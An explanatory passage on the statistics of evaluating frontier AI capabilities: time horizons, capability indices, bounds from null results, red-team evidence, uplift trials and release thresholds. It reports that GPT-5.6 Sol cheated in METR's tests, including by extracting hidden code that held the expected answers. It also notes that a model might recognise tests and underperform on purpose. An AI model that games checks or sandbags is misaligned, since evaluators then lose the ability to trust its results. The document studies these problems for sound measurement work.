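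The problem also occurs outside METR's suite. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the length of tasks the model can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra came close to saturating the tasks, and the estimate was only a range from 8 minutes to 1 hour.

METR has since added harder tasks and, on 20 November 2026, published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes much longer tasks and open-ended tasks that require judgement. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models did much worse where judgement mattered. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its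 staff considered none of them useful. Longer tasks can supply the failures missing at the top of the curve. But if models are much weaker at judgement than at coding, a single time horizon will depend heavily on how many tasks of each kind the suite contains.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

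| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

A bootstrap can't capture uncertainty about how to score cheating because it resamples attempts that METR has already scored. It estimates how the result would vary with different tasks and attempts under the same scoring rule. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks, of which 30 are honest successes, 30 are cheating and 40 are failures. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 60% if cheating counts as success. With 10,000 attempts in the same proportions, each rate would have a confidence interval of about ±1 percentage point, but the three rates would be just as far apart.

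None of the three rules for scoring a cheating attempt is clearly right. Counting it as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do, although in a hacking test the exploit may itself be evidence of a dangerous skill. Discarding such attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on comparable tasks, and it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Evaluators could close the loopholes and run those tasks again. They would also have to word the prompts and task instructions carefully, since METR believes that these influence how often a model cheats.

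METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol falls short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That is reasonable evidence, but the trend can't show whether a particular model has departed from it, which a capability test is partly meant to detect.

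### Epoch's capability index

Epoch AI places models on a difficulty scale without human times. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, using the same logistic form as a two-parameter item model but with whole benchmarks in place of items:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Two models can be placed on the same scale even if they were run on different benchmarks, provided that other models' results link those benchmarks.

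Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models by least squares, minimising the sum of the squared prediction errors (the loss). To draw a model's error bar, they shifted its estimated capability until the loss rose by 5%. The bar shows how sensitive the fit is to that estimate, but it has no stated probability of containing the true value. Its width also depends on data from unrelated models. If Epoch doubled the number of scores by adding such models, the total loss would roughly double, and so would the increase that counts as 5%. The original model's error bar would then grow by about 40%.

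Epoch AI's *Methodology* now describes a Bayesian version. It estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and gives each model a 90% credible interval, which is another name for a Bayesian interval. Capabilities and difficulties have flat priors, so the data largely determine them. The noise in a score has a standard deviation of

2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

where μ is the expected score and σ is a noise level that the fit estimates for each benchmark. If σ is 10 points, the noise is 10 points at an expected score of 50% but only 2 points at 99%. Least squares had treated both scores as equally noisy. To limit the effect of saturated benchmarks, Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

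The fit produces thousands of joint draws of all these values. As in the earlier Bayesian rankings, an analyst can compare two models by counting the draws in which one is ahead. Counting draws is better than checking whether the models' intervals overlap, because errors in a shared benchmark's difficulty partly cancel out, as they do in paired tests. Epoch AI lists o1 at 142.7 (90% interval 140.9 to 143.7) and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). These intervals overlap, but if the errors are roughly normal, the probability that Gemini is ahead is 88% with independent errors and 94% with errors that correlate at 0.5.

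Comparisons with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-5 are simpler because Epoch fixes the scale by setting their scores to 130 and 150, so neither has an interval. Any other model's interval already describes its position relative to those two. If the whole interval lies above 150, the model is probably better than GPT-5.

The new intervals still depend on the assumption that one number describes a model's capability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images, where Gemini models did better than predicted.

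### Thresholds in hours or index points

A threshold of "a 16-hour time horizon" is incomplete unless the developer also states the success rate, the task suite, the curve used and how cheating is treated, since each can change whether a model reaches the threshold. On its fitted curve, Opus 4.6 has a time horizon below 16 hours at a 50% success rate but above 100 hours at 20%. When METR (2026) moved to its current task suite in January, the time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

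The interval for Mythos Preview contains 16 hours, so it can't show whether the model is above or below such a threshold. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though the pace may have picked up since 2024. At the seven-month rate, the range from 8.5 to 55 hours covers about 19 months of progress, while the correction of up to 20% covers about two. A developer would therefore gain more from adding long tasks than from refining the curve further.

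Epoch AI notes that a model's index value may shift slightly even if the model's own data have not changed, because Epoch fits all its data jointly. A developer that sets a threshold on the index would therefore need to choose one version of the fit in advance and keep it, or recalculate the threshold whenever the scale changes. Converting index values into hours adds further error. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, an error of 0.1 on their original scale, where GPT-5 scored 2.65, changes the predicted time horizon by about 45%.

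Thresholds for the speed of AI research raise the same problem. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, on the benchmark index Anthropic uses, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. The interval includes 2, so it would not settle whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold set at double the earlier pace. Anthropic's threshold instead refers to "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the company has probably already crossed it.

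Hours on a benchmark also overstate what a model can do in ordinary work. METR uses self-contained tasks that software can score, and it found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data published by OpenAI and Google, that horizons on real research work are much shorter than those on benchmarks and that the gap is growing. A developer that sets its threshold in benchmark hours should therefore choose the number by studying what models with that score can do in practice.

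An evaluator could test the threshold directly, without a fitted curve, by measuring the success rate on tasks of the chosen length. The five longest tasks in METR's suite are too few for this. If a model solved all five, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for its true rate would start at 48%, and if it solved none, the interval would end at 52%. Neither result would show whether the rate is above 50%. With forty 16-hour tasks, the interval would extend about 15 points either side of the measured rate. Timing one person on each task would take 640 hours of skilled work, and a single timing could still be wrong by a factor of 3.

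## What a test without successes can prove

Even when a model fails every item in a test, the failures limit how high its true success rate can plausibly be. A *null result* is an evaluation that records no successes, or no detectable difference between two groups. Developers use null results as evidence that a model is below a capability threshold. The strength of that evidence depends partly on the number of attempts and partly on whether the testers would have elicited the capability if the model had it.

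### The bound after n failures

If the true rate is p, one run fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% bound is the rate at which n failures out of n would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 40 items, the 40th root of 0.05 is 0.928, so the bound is 7.2%. For larger tests, the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. The last column of the table shows what a true rate equal to the bound would mean for an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts.

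| Failures, with no successes | 95% bound on the true rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

A test with no successes is therefore reassuring about an attacker's chances only if it includes many more attempts than the attacker might make.

The bound for 40 items is lower than the 8.8% upper limit of the two-sided interval given earlier because it puts the whole 5% error allowance on one side. Choosing one method over the other can change a verdict. If a model fails all five of METR's longest tasks, the two-sided interval ends at 52%, but the one-sided bound is 45%, which is below a 50% threshold. A developer should therefore choose the method before the test.

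The formula also requires independent trials, so here too, repeated runs and tasks from a shared source add less information than independent ones. If a model fails 40 tasks ten times each, the bound for 400 independent failures is 0.75%, but the true success rate on new tasks could still be about 7%. If the 40 tasks come from eight software projects and success depends entirely on the project, there are only eight independent failures and the bound is 31%. When every run fails, the results don't vary within or between projects, so an evaluator has to estimate the dependence from other data.

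A single success among the 40 tasks raises the bound from 7.2% to 11.3%. It also shows that the model can sometimes do what the test measures, which no number of failures can rule out completely. One grading error that rejects a valid solution would hide that success.

### Putting the burden of proof on absence

An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no effect until the data show otherwise. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) reverses this assumption. Its test assumes that the model's success rate is at or above the threshold, and evaluators conclude that the capability is absent only if as few successes as they observed would be unlikely at that rate.

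Suppose the threshold is a success rate of 10%. The table shows how many trials a test at the 5% significance level needs if it allows zero, one or two successes, and how often models below the threshold would pass.

| Successes allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 75% | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 92% | 32% |
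| 2 | 61 | 98% | 41% |

With only 10 trials, no result could support a claim that the capability is absent, because a model exactly at the threshold would fail all ten 35% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

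The table also shows that a test that allows no successes can fail a model far below the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 1% would fail the 29-trial test one time in four. The developer can reduce this risk by running a longer test that allows one or two successes, but it has to choose the rule in advance. If it runs 29 trials, gets one success and then extends the test to 46, a model exactly at the threshold has a 7% chance of passing at one of the two stages, rather than 5%.

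### Stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient

A sequential test, such as PACE in the earlier section, avoids this penalty even if the developer checks the results after every trial. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the *sequential probability ratio test* and report that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

The test keeps a running score of how much better one rate explains the results than another. As *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) explains for yes-or-no trials, each result adds the logarithm of its probability under one rate divided by its probability under the other. Suppose the developer wants to distinguish a dangerous rate of 10% from a harmless rate of 1%. The changes in the score are

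success: ln(0.10/0.01) = +2.30

failure: ln(0.90/0.99) = −0.095

The test stops at an upper limit of ln((1 − β)/α) or a lower limit of ln(β/(1 − α)), where α is the allowed rate of false alarms and β the allowed rate of missed capabilities. If both are 5%, the limits are +2.94 and −2.94.

With these settings, we can conclude that the model is at the harmless rate if the first 31 trials are all failures, and that it is at the dangerous rate if two of the first 19 are successes. After one success, the test can still end with a verdict of harmless at 57 trials. For a model with a true rate of 1%, the test would take about 40 trials on average, about a third fewer than the 61 that a fixed-length test needs to keep both error rates below 5%. An individual test can take longer than that, however, and runs to at least 82 trials if there are only two successes and they don't both fall within the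 first 19.

### Several capabilities at once

A developer that tests five capabilities has five chances to declare one absent by mistake. If all five rates were exactly at their thresholds and the tests were independent, at least one test at the 5% level would wrongly pass 23% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of capabilities, so each test has to pass at the 1% level. At a 10% threshold, this raises the number of failures needed from 29 to 44. The *Simes method* is less strict, and compares the five p-values, sorted from smallest to largest, with 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. If any p-value is below its limit, that result alone shows only that at least one of the five capabilities is absent.

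Whether the developer needs a correction depends on what it claims. If it releases the model only when all five tests pass, and claims that all five capabilities are absent, it can run each test at the 5% significance level. The claim is wrong only if at least one rate has reached its threshold, and the test for that capability would wrongly pass at most 5% of the time. The developer needs a correction if it reports each absence as a separate finding.

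### How far a clean result should change beliefs

A bound rules out high rates, but it doesn't measure how much more probable a lower rate has become. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for red-team tests, in which evaluators play the part of attackers and try to get harmful output from a model. The calculation compares an elevated rate u with an acceptable rate s. A clean result on n independent prompts multiplies the odds that the model is at the elevated rate by

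likelihood ratio = ((1 − u)/(1 − s))ⁿ

Kaur's *evidential ceiling* is the largest factor by which one result can shift those odds within a given testing budget. For evidence of safety, a test with a fixed set of prompts reaches this ceiling when the evaluator uses the whole budget and observes no successes.

Suppose the elevated rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%. Each harmless response multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. It takes 138 such responses to halve the odds and 458 to reduce them tenfold. Only 299 are needed to bring the 95% upper bound below 1%. A model with a 1% rate would give 299 harmless responses in a row 5% of the time, and a model with a 0.5% rate would do so 22% of the time, so this result favours the lower rate by a factor of only about 4.5.

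The table gives Kaur's figures for rarer harms, always comparing the elevated rate with half that rate.

| Elevated rate | Prompts to halve the odds | Prompts for a 95% bound below that rate | Prompts to reduce the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 299,572 | 460,514 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model's harmful response rate is thought equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, and the model gives no harmful response to any of the prompts, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If the two candidate rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate only to 44%.

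For any budget, there is therefore a rate below which a clean result can't shift the odds by the required factor. If N is the largest feasible number of independent prompts, f the required factor and r the acceptable rate divided by the elevated one, this rate is approximately

smallest testable rate = ln(f)/(N × (1 − r))

A test with 100,000 prompts can halve the odds only for rates above 0.0014%, or about 1 in 72,000. The rates for weapons-related harms are largely unmeasured, so Kaur doesn't claim that they are that low, but argues that developers would need other kinds of evidence if they were. How much the odds must fall depends on the consequences of each error, which the next section discusses.

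These requirements are stricter than some decisions need because they compare a rate with half that rate. If the realistic alternative to a 1% rate is that the model can't do the task at all, 299 failures reduce the odds of the 1% rate twentyfold. But using this alternative only halves the smallest testable rate, so the problem with very rare harms remains.

A single harmful response can also be evidence for the lower of two possible rates. Over 520 prompts, a model with a 1% rate would average about five harmful responses and a model with a 0.5% rate between two and three, so exactly one is evidence for the lower rate. If the rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful response favours the higher rate, and does so more strongly than zero harmful responses would favour the lower. One reproducible case is enough to show that the model can produce such a response.

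### The testers' share of the result

A success rate depends on the elicitation, the scoring rule and how the evaluator samples attempts, as well as on the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore argues that a failure to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the capability is absent. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best elicitation, and later fine-tuning or better tools could enable the model to succeed at tasks it had failed.

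Kaur shows how a developer could measure part of this problem. Let q₁ be the probability that a testing procedure succeeds against a dangerous model, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed attempt multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). If a team of experts would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, one failed attempt divides the odds by nine. A fixed set of prompts with a 0.1% success rate against dangerous models and 0.05% against acceptable ones would need about 4,400 failed attempts for the same reduction.

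A failed campaign is strong evidence that a model is acceptable only if the experts would fail much more often against an acceptable model than against a dangerous one. If they would succeed 85% of the time even against an acceptable model, five failed campaigns reduce the odds that the model is dangerous by less than the single campaign did. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the experts choose each prompt in response to earlier answers. A second trial requires a different team that starts again without knowing what the first team tried.

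To estimate q₁, the developer needs a *positive control*, a model known to have the capability. That estimate has sampling error too. If the procedure succeeds in 9 of 10 campaigns against the control, the 95% interval for q₁ runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. At the lower end, with q₀ still at 10%, one failed campaign against the new model would only halve the odds instead of reducing them ninefold. The estimate could also be too high if the new model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms while the control does not.

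If the scoring rule also counts partial progress, the grader will record more events, so a result of zero events can be informative with fewer attempts. But the developer then has to establish how partial progress relates to full success. Few developers publish enough information for others to do these calculations. In nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one measure of harmful responses reported with both an exact count and an exact total.

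### Tasks with several steps

A dangerous task may require a long series of successful steps, and a model that completes it once in a million attempts would almost never do so in a test. Evaluators therefore often divide the task into milestones and start the model from a prepared state before each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what failures at every milestone imply about a campaign of many attempts. This depends heavily on how much progress the model loses when it fails.

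Suppose a task has four milestones and a model fails all ten attempts at each, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask how many attempts the model could make in deployment before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

The first step is to find the success rates that give the highest chance of passing all four milestones in succession, among those the record doesn't exclude. These turn out to be equal rates of 1 − 0.025^(1/40), or 8.8%, at which forty failures would happen 2.5% of the time. The chance of passing all four milestones is then 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600.

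If each failure sends the model back to the beginning, it has to succeed four times in a row. In B attempts, there are B − 3 places where such a run could end, so

chance of completion ≤ (B − 3) × 0.088⁴

This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A more exact, computer-assisted calculation extends the limit to 185.

If the model keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes, which don't have to be consecutive. At a success rate of 8.8%, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11, so the limit is 10 attempts. In 169 attempts, the chance would be over 99.9%. Forty failures are therefore compatible with either a negligible risk or near-certain completion, depending on whether the model keeps its progress.

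In many real tasks, checkpoints save progress after some milestones but not others. If checkpoints make the model almost certain to complete part of the task within the budget, testing that part further adds very little. In the limit of rare risks, the most efficient plan divides the tests equally among the milestones in the parts that remain unlikely to be completed. Saved progress can greatly increase the number of tests needed. To show that a million attempts have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing four milestones, an evaluator needs about 1,200 failures if every failure erases all progress, but about 16 million if failures erase none of it.

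These limits depend on an assumption that the tests don't check, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the *transport assumption*. The model's chance of success at each milestone in deployment, whatever happened earlier, must be no higher than its chance from the state the evaluator prepared. The assumption fails if the model learns from its mistakes or reaches a milestone in a better position than the prepared one. It also fails if attempts share a hidden cause. Suppose that in 5% of campaigns the model hits on an approach that makes every attempt succeed, and in the rest it always fails. Tests that start afresh each time would show a 5% success rate at each milestone of a two-step task. If attempts were independent, the chance of completing the task in two attempts would be 0.25%, but the actual chance is 5%. The calculation also assumes the model can't skip a milestone or find another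 route.

The forty failures come from a 2024 evaluation in which Phuong and colleagues tested Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra on a task called "Implement paper". Both models failed all ten unguided runs at each of its four milestones. The published analysis used a Bayesian interval to put the chance of success in one complete trial below 1 in 2,700, and gave no guarantee for repeated attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say their limits of 169 and 10 attempts depend on the transport assumption. That assumption is a serious weakness, because later work they cite found that milestone methods can underestimate how often models complete whole tasks.

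### A biology trial with 153 novices

Tests of how much a model helps people can also give null results, which are harder to interpret because people may succeed without the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked on tasks that represent the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed three of these tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

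The completion rate was 5.2% (4 of 77) for people with language models and 6.6% (5 of 76) for people with the internet alone. The ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, which would have given the trial 90% power. The tasks were much harder than they expected, and they call the trial underpowered. At the completion rate seen in the internet group, it had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

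Other measures gave some evidence of a benefit. People with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a larger share of them reached each of the 22 intermediate steps except one. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model and estimated that language models increase success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any increase at 86%. They chose this analysis after the trial, and it assumes the tasks are similar enough that results on one help estimate the effect on another, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison with the same interval.

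Better models or more skilled users might also have produced a different result. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalyzed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image.

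Written tests can give the opposite impression. In another study, described in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices with language models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, above the experts' average of 22%. Both findings can be true because answering questions about an experiment is different from carrying it out. A developer whose threshold concerns practical help to novices should give more weight to a laboratory trial than to a written test, but only if the trial is large enough and the models are current.

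### Showing that an effect is small enough

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends equivalence testing when a study finds no significant difference. Researchers set a margin in advance, as in Singh's comparisons of compressed models, and then run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for the upper margin and one for the lower. Both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the margins. For a release decision, the upper test is usually enough.

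Whether the biology trial establishes safety depends on the margin, the largest effect considered acceptable. If the margin were a doubling of the completion rate, the trial would not establish safety, because its interval extends to 2.62. The trial would rule out a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of an effect large enough to cause concern. Choosing a margin of three after seeing the interval would prove nothing. A trial would need roughly 400 people per group, about five times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling if language models make no difference and 6% of each group succeeds.

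Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend planning for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern, since missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. For the same reason, they advise against relying on strict corrections such as Bonferroni's, which make it harder to detect an increase in harm in a trial. The correction has a cautious effect in Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test because they start from the assumption that the capability is present, so a stricter threshold makes it harder to conclude that the capability is absent.

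Ratios can mislead when the comparison group has no successes. Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift as the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it, and treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the model has made the impossible possible. But if none of 10 people without AI succeeds, their true success rate could be as high as 26%, so a few successes among people with AI would make the ratio infinite even if AI had made no difference.

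### Worst cases that sampling cannot exclude

All these bounds concern the average rate over a population of attempts. A stronger claim, such as that no input can make a model do something dangerous, may be impossible to establish by testing alone. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves this for *black-box* evaluation, in which the evaluator sees only the model's responses.

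The proof compares a model that never succeeds with one that succeeds only on a hidden block of inputs. Suppose there are 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, or about 1.1 trillion, and the block contains one million of them at a random position. An evaluator who tries 250,000 inputs has at most a 23% chance of hitting the block. If the evaluator misses it, every attempt fails, just as with the model that never succeeds. Any estimate of the number of inputs on which the model succeeds will then be wrong by at least half a million for one of the two models. Choosing each input based on earlier responses doesn't help, because the two models' responses are identical until the evaluator hits the block.

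Random sampling can still support a claim about the average. After 250,000 failures on randomly chosen inputs, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 0.0012%. But a rate at that bound would mean about 13 million dangerous inputs, and an attacker would need to know only one of them.

Wu and colleagues prove the result for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations, and expect something similar to hold for neural networks. They prove that some circuits can hide such a block, but not that language models trained in the usual way do. The result also does not hold for models with enough known structure. For example, a parity function checks whether a chosen set of input bits contains an odd number of ones. Unless it always outputs zero, it outputs one on exactly half of all inputs. If a model is known to be a parity function, a test of ten random inputs would therefore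 miss a nonzero function less than one time in a thousand. Wu and colleagues leave open which structural properties of more realistic models would allow a comparable guarantee.

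## From an uncertain estimate to a release decision

A developer who has correctly calculated the error in a score still needs a rule for deciding whether to release the model. With a threshold of 50%, reasonable rules lead to different decisions about a checkpoint that solved 18 of 40 tasks.

### Three rules for the same score

Under the *raw-score rule*, a model passes if it solves 19 or fewer of the 40 tasks, regardless of the uncertainty in its score, so the checkpoint passes.

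The *upper-bound rule* clears a model only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate lies below the threshold. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose this test for absence, with the threshold at 50%. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would solve 14 or fewer tasks 4% of the time and 15 or fewer 8% of the time, so the rule clears a model only if it solves 14 or fewer. The checkpoint fails because it solved more than 14.

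Under the *cost rule*, the developer treats the threshold as crossed when the expected cost of missing a crossing exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm. If all true success rates were equally likely before the test, then after 18 successes there is a 27% probability that the true rate is 50% or more. Whether that is low enough to treat the threshold as not crossed depends on how much worse a missed crossing would be than a false alarm.

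The table shows how often a model passes under the first two rules.

| True rate | Cleared by the raw-score rule (19 or fewer) | Cleared by the upper-bound rule (14 or fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99% | 81% |
| 35% | 96% | 57% |
| 40% | 87% | 32% |
| 45% | 68% | 13% |
| 50% | 44% | 4% |
| 55% | 21% | 1% |
| 60% | 7% | 0.1% |

The chance of clearing a model falls along an S-shaped curve as its true rate rises. Under the raw-score rule, the curve stays near 100% for weak models, drops most steeply just below the threshold and is close to zero by 65%. The upper-bound rule shifts the curve about 12 points to the left. This almost eliminates missed crossings, but a model with a true rate of 35%, well below the threshold, passes only a little over half the time.

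### A model exactly at the threshold

Under the raw-score rule, a model with a true rate of exactly 50% passes 44% of the time with 40 tasks, 48% with 400 and 49% with 4,000. More tasks bring its score closer to 50%, but the score is still about as likely to fall below the threshold as above it.

Factories have the same problem when they approve a production process by comparing a quality index with a fixed cutoff, often after measuring only 20 to 50 parts. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, prove that the chance of approving a process exactly at the cutoff approaches 50% as the sample size n grows. They also show that the range of true values for which the verdict is unstable narrows in proportion to 1/√n. In the AI example with 40 tasks, the raw-score verdict is wrong at least one time in five for true rates between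 about 42% and 55%. With 400 tasks, that range narrows to between about 48% and 52%. A larger test therefore leaves fewer models in the unstable range, but it doesn't settle the verdict on a model at the centre of that range.

The upper-bound rule also has an unstable range, but its errors there are safer. With 40 tasks, a model with a true rate of about 36% is about as likely to pass as to fail. With 400 tasks, the highest passing score is 183, or 45.75%, and the true rate at which passing and failing are equally likely rises to about 46%. A wrong verdict on either model is a false alarm, because its true rate is below the threshold. At the threshold itself, the rule misses no more than 5% of crossings, whatever the sample size.

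### Deriving the cost rule

Let P be the probability that the true rate has reached the threshold, and let R be the cost of a missed crossing divided by the cost of a false alarm. If a false alarm costs 1 unit, the expected costs are

treating the model as below the threshold: R × P

treating the model as having crossed it: 1 − P

The first cost is larger when R × P > 1 − P, which rearranges to

P > 1/(1 + R)

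If a missed crossing is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should treat the threshold as crossed whenever the probability that it has been crossed exceeds 5%. Kaur derives the same rule in terms of odds. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies it outside dangerous capabilities, to the allocation of donated kidneys, where wrongly taking a kidney out of the standard order is half as bad as wrongly keeping it in. R is therefore 0.5, and a kidney stays in the standard order only if the probability that it belongs there is at least two thirds.

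The next table applies the rule to the 40 tasks, again starting from the assumption that all true rates are equally likely.

| Cost ratio R | Treat as crossed above this probability | Highest score that clears a model | Cleared at a true rate of 35% | Cleared at a true rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 19 | 96% | 44% |
| 4 | 20% | 17 | 88% | 21% |
| 9 | 10% | 15 | 69% | 8% |
| 19 | 5% | 14 | 57% | 4% |
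| 99 | 1% | 12 | 31% | 1% |

The raw-score rule gives the same verdicts as R = 1, apart from a tie at 20 successes, so a developer who uses it is acting as if a missed crossing were no worse than a false alarm. The upper-bound rule gives the same verdicts as R = 19, but its 5% limits how often a model at the threshold would pass, whereas the 5% in the cost rule is the probability that this particular model has crossed.

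The checkpoint with 18 successes passes only if R is below about 2.8. A developer who picks R after seeing the score can therefore choose the verdict, which is a good reason to write R down before the test.

The passing score also depends on the prior. If the developer's earlier evidence counts as much as 20 tasks, and similar models solved 10 of them, the highest passing score at R = 19 falls from 14 to 13. If they solved 8, it rises to 15. The effect is modest here, but with rare harms the prior can determine how much testing is needed. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If the regulator starts with even odds that the model is unsafe, testing must reduce those odds a hundredfold. Distinguishing a harmful-response rate of 1% from one of 0.5% then takes 915 harmless responses in a row, and distinguishing 0.1% from 0.05%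 takes 9,204. If the odds were already 10 to 1 that the model was safe, 458 would be enough for the first comparison.

Using a single cost ratio R also assumes that all threshold crossings are equally harmful. For the checkpoint with 18 successes, the probability that the true rate is 60% or more is only about 3%, so most of the 27% probability of a crossing comes from rates not far above the threshold. If harm rises steeply with ability, R should be smaller for this checkpoint than for one that might be far above the threshold. A developer with enough information could assign a level of harm to each possible true rate and average over the distribution.

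### How large a safety margin should be

A *safety margin* is a gap between the score that triggers action and the threshold itself. The cost rule determines the part of the margin that covers sampling error. With a large test and no strong prior, it is approximately

margin = z × √(T(1 − T)/n)

where T is the threshold, n is the number of tasks and z is the number of standard errors that leaves a probability of 1/(1 + R) in one tail of the normal distribution. For R = 19, z is 1.64, so the margin is 13 points with 40 tasks, 4 points with 400 and just over 1 point with 4,000. For R = 99, z is 2.33 and the margin with 40 tasks rises to 18 points.

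Other errors need their own margin. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends a large margin for any argument that a model cannot do something dangerous, because people may later build better tools around it. METR (2026) similarly warned that trials of AI assistance in biology might underestimate what a model can do in the real world because of the conditions in which they are run. The model's ability may also rise between tests if training continues.

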